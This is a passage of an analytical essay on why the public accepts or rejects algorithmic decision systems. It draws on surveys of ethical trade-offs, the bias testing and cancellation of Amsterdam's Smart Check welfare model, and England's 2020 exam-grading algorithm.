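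The preference for privacy over performance can be reconciled with the British finding that accuracy influenced people more than data sharing, if people put privacy first when the loss of accuracy is modest. Jakesch and colleagues asked only whether to accept predictions that "may" be less accurate, without saying by how much. In the British parking surveys, keeping data private was worth 7 or 8 points, and raising accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent was worth 7 or 4.

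In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) surveyed 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Participants imagined a medical treatment, a loan application or a course of study, and chose eleven times between two AI systems, each with four of eleven ethical principles. Overall, they favoured privacy, fairness and transparency, and cared least about sustainability and solidarity, but preferences differed meaningfully between countries and situations.

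Transparency did much better here than in Britain. One likely reason is that Carroll and colleagues left out accuracy and cost, so a participant could choose a transparent system without accepting more errors or a higher price. The experiment ranks the principles, but it does not show how much accuracy or money people would give up for them.

Their largest group, 47 per cent of participants, had no particular preference except for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call these people "ethically disengaged" and see them as a reason for stronger regulation. Such regulation may well be desirable, but a lack of preference doesn't show that people want a regulator to decide for them. Some may have been clicking through without paying attention. In the British survey, only 479 of the 2,143 respondents passed all three attention checks, although the main results held up among those who did. The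 preference for responsibility is more informative because it fits with the importance that German respondents gave to liability and British respondents gave to appeals.

### A price for safeguards in child protection

In *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care*, Gibbons (2025) registered a plan for a British experiment to measure how much accuracy people would give up for safeguards. The plan was to ask 2,211 adults about software that helps social workers decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. Respondents read that, of every 100 children, social workers alone judge 80 correctly, close the cases of 10 who are at risk, and needlessly investigate 10 who are safe. They then choose between programs that reduce each kind of error by 0 to 10 children, and that differ in how openly they work and in whether they give social workers a recommendation or a preliminary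 decision.

The analysis divides the effect of a safeguard by the effect of preventing one error. If public information about the program raised its appeal by 0.4 units and one fewer missed child raised it by 0.2, respondents would be willing to leave 0.4/0.2 = 2 more children in every 100 at risk in exchange for the information. It is much harder to accept that trade-off lightly than to tick a box for transparency. The method also lets the trade-off vary from person to person, so it can reveal opposing groups that an average would hide. The registry entry, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

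### What the answers can justify

Most respondents in these studies were not people whom the systems would judge. The British residents who chose a visa system will rarely need a British work visa, and the sample did not include people who do. Gibbons asks respondents to imagine being a council worker, not a parent under suspicion. A larger sample of the general public would not solve this. If software falsely accused one taxpayer in 200, a survey of 1,099 people would include only five or six of the accused, and their answers would barely change the average.

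Mourali and colleagues acknowledge that people who have applied for loans, particularly those from disadvantaged groups, may weigh accuracy and fairness differently. Their results are consistent with this, since women and black respondents supported equal impact more than men and white respondents did. But Jakesch and colleagues' findings on discrimination suggest that experience does not always have this effect.

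Judgements may also change once people know the result. In *Artificial fairness?*, a study of police decisions, participants thought a decision less biased if it turned out well, whether or not an algorithm was involved. An applicant who approves of a credit model in a survey may therefore call the same model unfair after it turns her down. The refusal may have distorted her judgement, or she may have learned something about the model that the survey did not tell her.

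The choices are also hypothetical, so nobody in these studies lost a loan or paid £100 for a permit. Everyone saw a table of facts that, as Horvath and colleagues note, people seldom have or look for in real life. Several of the surveys also predate the spread of chatbots, which may have changed what people expect of AI. The findings that recur are safer to rely on than any single figure. Across the studies, people give up some accuracy for other properties, become less willing to do so as the loss of accuracy grows, and want somebody to answer for mistakes.

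Even a perfect survey of what people want would not show that a system is acceptable, since a popular credit model can still wrong a small minority. Jakesch and colleagues argue more generally that people's preferences do not settle what developers ought to do. They propose a more modest use for such surveys, which is to make developers justify any choice that goes against a widely held preference. A bank that wanted to abolish appeals in exchange for slightly better predictions would then have to give a reason that satisfied the people it refuses credit.

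## Why a system improved on one property can still be refused

The surveys mostly asked which system people preferred, but outside a survey people can refuse all of them. A short argument explains why they may do so even after developers have improved the system:

1. People object to a system on several grounds. They may find it unfair or inaccurate, but they may also reject its purpose, doubt that anyone needs it, or distrust the organisation that runs it.
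2. Improving one property answers only the objections about that property.
3. The improvement may damage another property and so create new objections.
4. Improving one property therefore does not secure acceptance.

The conclusion would hold even if improving one property never damaged another. But it depends on at least one of the remaining objections being serious enough to make people refuse the system, which is an assumption missing from the list. Whether one is that serious is a question of fact, and the answer may differ from case to case.

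### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers screen welfare applications and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the initial screening. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city aimed less to catch fraudsters than to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

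Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal in which officials using a risk-profiling algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. In its public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city promised that an employee would check every flag and that another would make the final decision on the benefit.

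The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on 11 months of earlier applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
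| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, the direction of the bias depends on the measure. Flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong, but non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

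Even if the model had wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating would still have been more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. Judging from the figures, about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones deserved investigation, so the model would have flagged 37 per cent of the remaining non-Dutch applicants and 28 per cent of the remaining Dutch ones.

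To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases that had deserved investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one, and the reverse applied to cases that had not deserved it. Nationality was not an input to the model, so the new weights could work only by changing how the model used features associated with nationality. Wrong flags became almost equally common among Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap widened between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other applicants. The share of flags that were wrong also differed more between the groups than before. The third premise of the argument therefore holds here, although the correction harmed other forms of fairness rather than a different property.

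### What the live pilot showed

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

| | By sex | By nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| Original model | Men, by 14% | Non-Dutch, by 30% |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

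Lighthouse Reports also found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and that the chance of finding something hardly changed. The city gives a more favorable account on its research site, Openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is better supported, because the journalists published the underlying counts, which the city had calculated for them. However, they say that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. If so, neither side could compare the two methods on the same applications.

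The model probably flagged too many people because it had learned from cases that caseworkers already found suspicious. More than half of those cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the cutoff would have reduced the number of flags. The reason the bias changed direction is much less clear, and some of the change may have been chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, which is 22 per cent more. A fair model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

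This makes "inconclusive" a reasonable description of the bias, but an inconclusive result did not meet the city's promise to rule discrimination out. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months of tests. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, instead stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

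### The people who wanted no model

In the autumn of 2021, city staff first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city in writing that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". The tests on earlier applications revealed the bias against migrants two months later.

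Openresearch.amsterdam lists three grounds for the advice. The Council thought it discriminatory to treat variables such as age as signs of risk. It considered using so much personal data disproportionate when irregularities were rare. It also worried that the city was using algorithms on citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The developers answered the first objection by removing age and other variables. They also took more care to show that they used personal data responsibly, but that does not answer someone who thinks the city should not use the data this way at all. No change to the model could answer the objection about democratic control. Members of the elected council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned for the pilot.

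The Council's proportionality argument is open to dispute. The Council pointed out in its letter that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so the city would score 1,000 people to find about 30. But caseworkers already read all 1,000 applications, and the city was also looking for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. The model added suspicion based on patterns in other people's cases. An applicant could reasonably object to that even if the patterns were accurate and the errors affected every group equally.

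Other critics objected to the purpose. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Council, thought the real problems were benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, constant demands for paperwork, and the city's distrust of recipients. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Henk Kroon, who helps recipients deal with the authorities, worried about who would run the system and feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls".

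Smart Check failed in two ways. The model did not stay fair, and some of the people it affected would have refused it even if it had. De Koning more or less conceded the second point when he told the reporters for Pulitzer Center that the whole Council was never going to support the idea. He blamed emotion and fear of another scandal, but whatever the cause, a better bias test would not have won the members over.

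The case is limited evidence, however, because fifteen people cannot speak for all of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, and nobody appears to have asked the rest. The Council's advice also did not stop the project. The city continued for another 20 months and gave up because it could not rule out discrimination. Smart Check therefore shows that affected people can have objections that making a system fairer would not resolve, but it does not show that such objections determine whether a project goes ahead.

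### England's exam grades in 2020

In the summer of 2020, a grading algorithm failed even though nearly everyone seemed to agree with its purpose. The British government had cancelled school exams because of the pandemic and told Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to award grades not much higher than the previous year's. Teachers supplied the grade each student would most likely have achieved, as Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) describes, and ranked the students in each subject. A statistical model then adjusted the grades, largely to fit each school's past results. The model was much simpler than most AI, but in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) the Office for Statistics Regulation argues that its lessons apply to any data-driven method of making public decisions.

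Ofqual consulted widely, and 89 per cent of respondents supported the proposed aims, according to its chair, Roger Taylor, in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*. But when the results came out, nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades were lower than the teachers' estimates, according to The Independent's *Ofqual suggests online exams could be option next summer*. After days of protest, the government agreed to give students the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

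Taylor gave MPs an example that shows what the students objected to. Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would do badly on the day and get a B. To keep the overall results the same, the algorithm had to give about 200 students a B, chosen using the teachers' rankings. If the rankings give no hint of who would have done badly, only 680 students get the grade they would have got in the exam (640 As and 40 Bs). Giving everyone an A would have been right for 800 students but would have raised the number of As by a quarter.

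The rankings presumably contained some information, so the real loss was probably smaller. Still, keeping grades consistent from year to year could make them less accurate for individual students. A student who did badly in an exam might accept a B, but these students had not taken an exam.

The evidence on fairness between groups did little to calm people. Taylor wrote that the attainment gap had not widened, and that private schools had less of an advantage than they would have had without the adjustment. But the method could not adjust the grades of very small classes, which are common in private schools, so those students tended to keep their teachers' more generous grades. At the hearing recorded in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020), the chair, Robert Halfon, cited government figures showing that grades of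 C and above were reduced by 10.42 per cent for students from lower socio-economic groups and 8.34 per cent for those from higher ones. But Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) found that students from higher groups lost more at A and A*.

Taylor concluded that a "better" algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, because students had no chance to show what they could do. He had an interest in saying so, since it shifts blame from Ofqual's design to the government's decision to cancel exams. Halfon summed up Taylor's statement as "Not me, guv". Taylor's best evidence is that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models and had to withdraw them too. But all four models relied on similar data and limits on grades, so their failure is weaker evidence about quite different algorithms.

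The Office for Statistics Regulation agrees that public confidence was always going to be hard to win, but thinks other choices might have helped, such as discussing the models' limits more openly. It also found that the regulators had mostly tested whether people accepted the process, rather than how they would react to its effects on individuals. The 89 per cent is less surprising given that people had approved an aim for the whole country before anyone knew whose grades would fall.

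Dropping the algorithm did not end the complaints. David Simmonds, an MP on the committee, said he had since received a lot more complaints about the change of policy than about the original results. Some students thought their teachers had underrated them, and they could appeal against the teacher's judgement only if they could show bias or a failure to do the job properly. Complaints to one MP are a poor sample, but they suggest that the problem was partly the students' lack of control, whether an algorithm or a teacher decided their grades.

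### When one improvement is enough

Both cases can also serve as evidence against the argument, because they suggest that addressing one concern can be enough if it outweighs all the others. Groot Wassink gave discrimination as his reason for stopping Smart Check. If the pilot had shown no bias, he might well have let it continue, whatever the Participation Council thought. In England, lack of control may have mattered so much that a short standardised test would have made the grades acceptable. Taylor told MPs that students would not see any future system as fair without something like it.

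Improving a property does not guarantee that people will accept a system, but it can lead them to accept it when their main objection concerns that property. Developers would have to find out the main objection before they start, and it may vary from person to person. The German survey on tax software found groups with opposite priorities, and in Amsterdam the alderman and the Council had different main concerns. A fair model might have satisfied the alderman without reducing the Council's opposition.

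People also accept systems that nobody has improved. The Office for Statistics Regulation notes that statistics help to set grade boundaries in a normal year too, and that people trust this process because it is familiar, though few understand it. Michelle Meadows, an Ofqual director, told the House of Commons Education Committee that the algorithm was about as accurate as exam marking, in which a second examiner may give the same work a different grade. Taylor told the same hearing that Ofqual had never expected the algorithm to come close to the accuracy of exams. Both can be right only if they meant different kinds of accuracy. But even if Meadows is right, people accept errors from a familiar exam that they would not accept from a new algorithm.

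Welfare applicants, like the card applicant with nowhere else to go, have little choice, so most of them would probably have said nothing if Amsterdam had kept Smart Check. People can accept a system out of habit or necessity even if it hasn't improved, so such acceptance doesn't support the idea that better properties produce acceptance.

A refusal can be a mistake as well. When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to screening by caseworkers, which the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. In England, protests led to the replacement of the adjusted grades with ones that, according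 to Taylor, were relatively worse for strong students from poor areas.

These complaints are fair, and they show that acceptance is the wrong standard if any refusal counts against a system. A refusal should count when people have reasons that others should take seriously, which is the test of reasonable rejection behind the assurance argument. The Participation Council's objection largely meets this test. It would be unreasonable to hold the system to a stricter standard than the existing process, but van der Vliet said that the Council had always considered that process discriminatory too, and its objection to treating applicants as suspects applies to both. The students' objection is also reasonable, because someone whose university place depends on a result can fairly ask for a chance to influence it, though this does not show that the students deserved the higher grade.

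### Taking part, contesting and not building

If people's objections are about a system's purpose, whether it is needed and who controls it, it seems natural to let them take part early, contest decisions and reject the whole project. Each of these measures can address objections that a higher fairness score cannot, but the two cases show how easily they go wrong.

Amsterdam let people take part, and the model had fewer variables as a result. But work had begun about two years before the Council saw it, and the members could only give advice. The *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* from the city's own Openresearch.amsterdam treat taking part in a design as very different from taking part in a decision, and advise officials to be clear from the start about what citizens can influence. Smart Check would have scored well on a checklist that included participation, because the city had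 consulted the right people, answered their questions and changed the model, but the score would not have shown that those people said no.

The Council's legal basis made a refusal awkward. Gemeente Amsterdam (2015), the city government, had set it up partly to increase support for how the city carried out welfare law. A body with that task can improve a policy, but appears to have failed if it rejects one. In January 2024 Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) abolished the Council, saying an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check. The Council's successor, created by Gemeente Amsterdam (2025), also has only the power to advise.

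Giving such a body a veto would solve that problem, but fifteen members could then block a system that most recipients would welcome, and they might not speak for future applicants. A more modest rule would require the elected council to vote on a project before development starts and to answer the affected group's objections in public. Early consultation also has to cover the right subject. Ofqual asked people about its aims early enough, but it learned little from their answers about how a student would feel when a grade fell.

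A right to contest a decision deals with errors in individual cases, which averages don't reveal. It works only if people have evidence to appeal with and a remedy that arrives in time. In 2020 students had no independent work to set against the teacher's estimate. Ofqual had counted on autumn exams as compensation, but universities had made no arrangements to hold places open, so for many students the remedy came too late. Under Smart Check, several employees would have reviewed a case before anyone lost a benefit, but much of the harm to an innocent applicant lay in the investigation itself, with its home visits and delayed payments, and a later appeal could not undo that harm.

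The remaining option is not to build the system. The Office for Statistics Regulation advises officials to consider whether a model is the right approach, and whether the public would accept it even if it were "right". Ofqual had told ministers that socially distanced exams would be best, delayed exams second best, and calculated grades a last resort. In Amsterdam, one elected council member wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff to contact people personally. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that preventing fraud may be better than detecting it, but finds it hard to say whether governments should stop using algorithms for detection.

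For refusal to be a real option, someone has to raise it before a city has spent four years and half a million euros on a system. Refusal also has a drawback that the system's opponents should acknowledge, which is that whatever the system would have replaced stays in place. Amsterdam's caseworkers went on screening applications after the pilot ended. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
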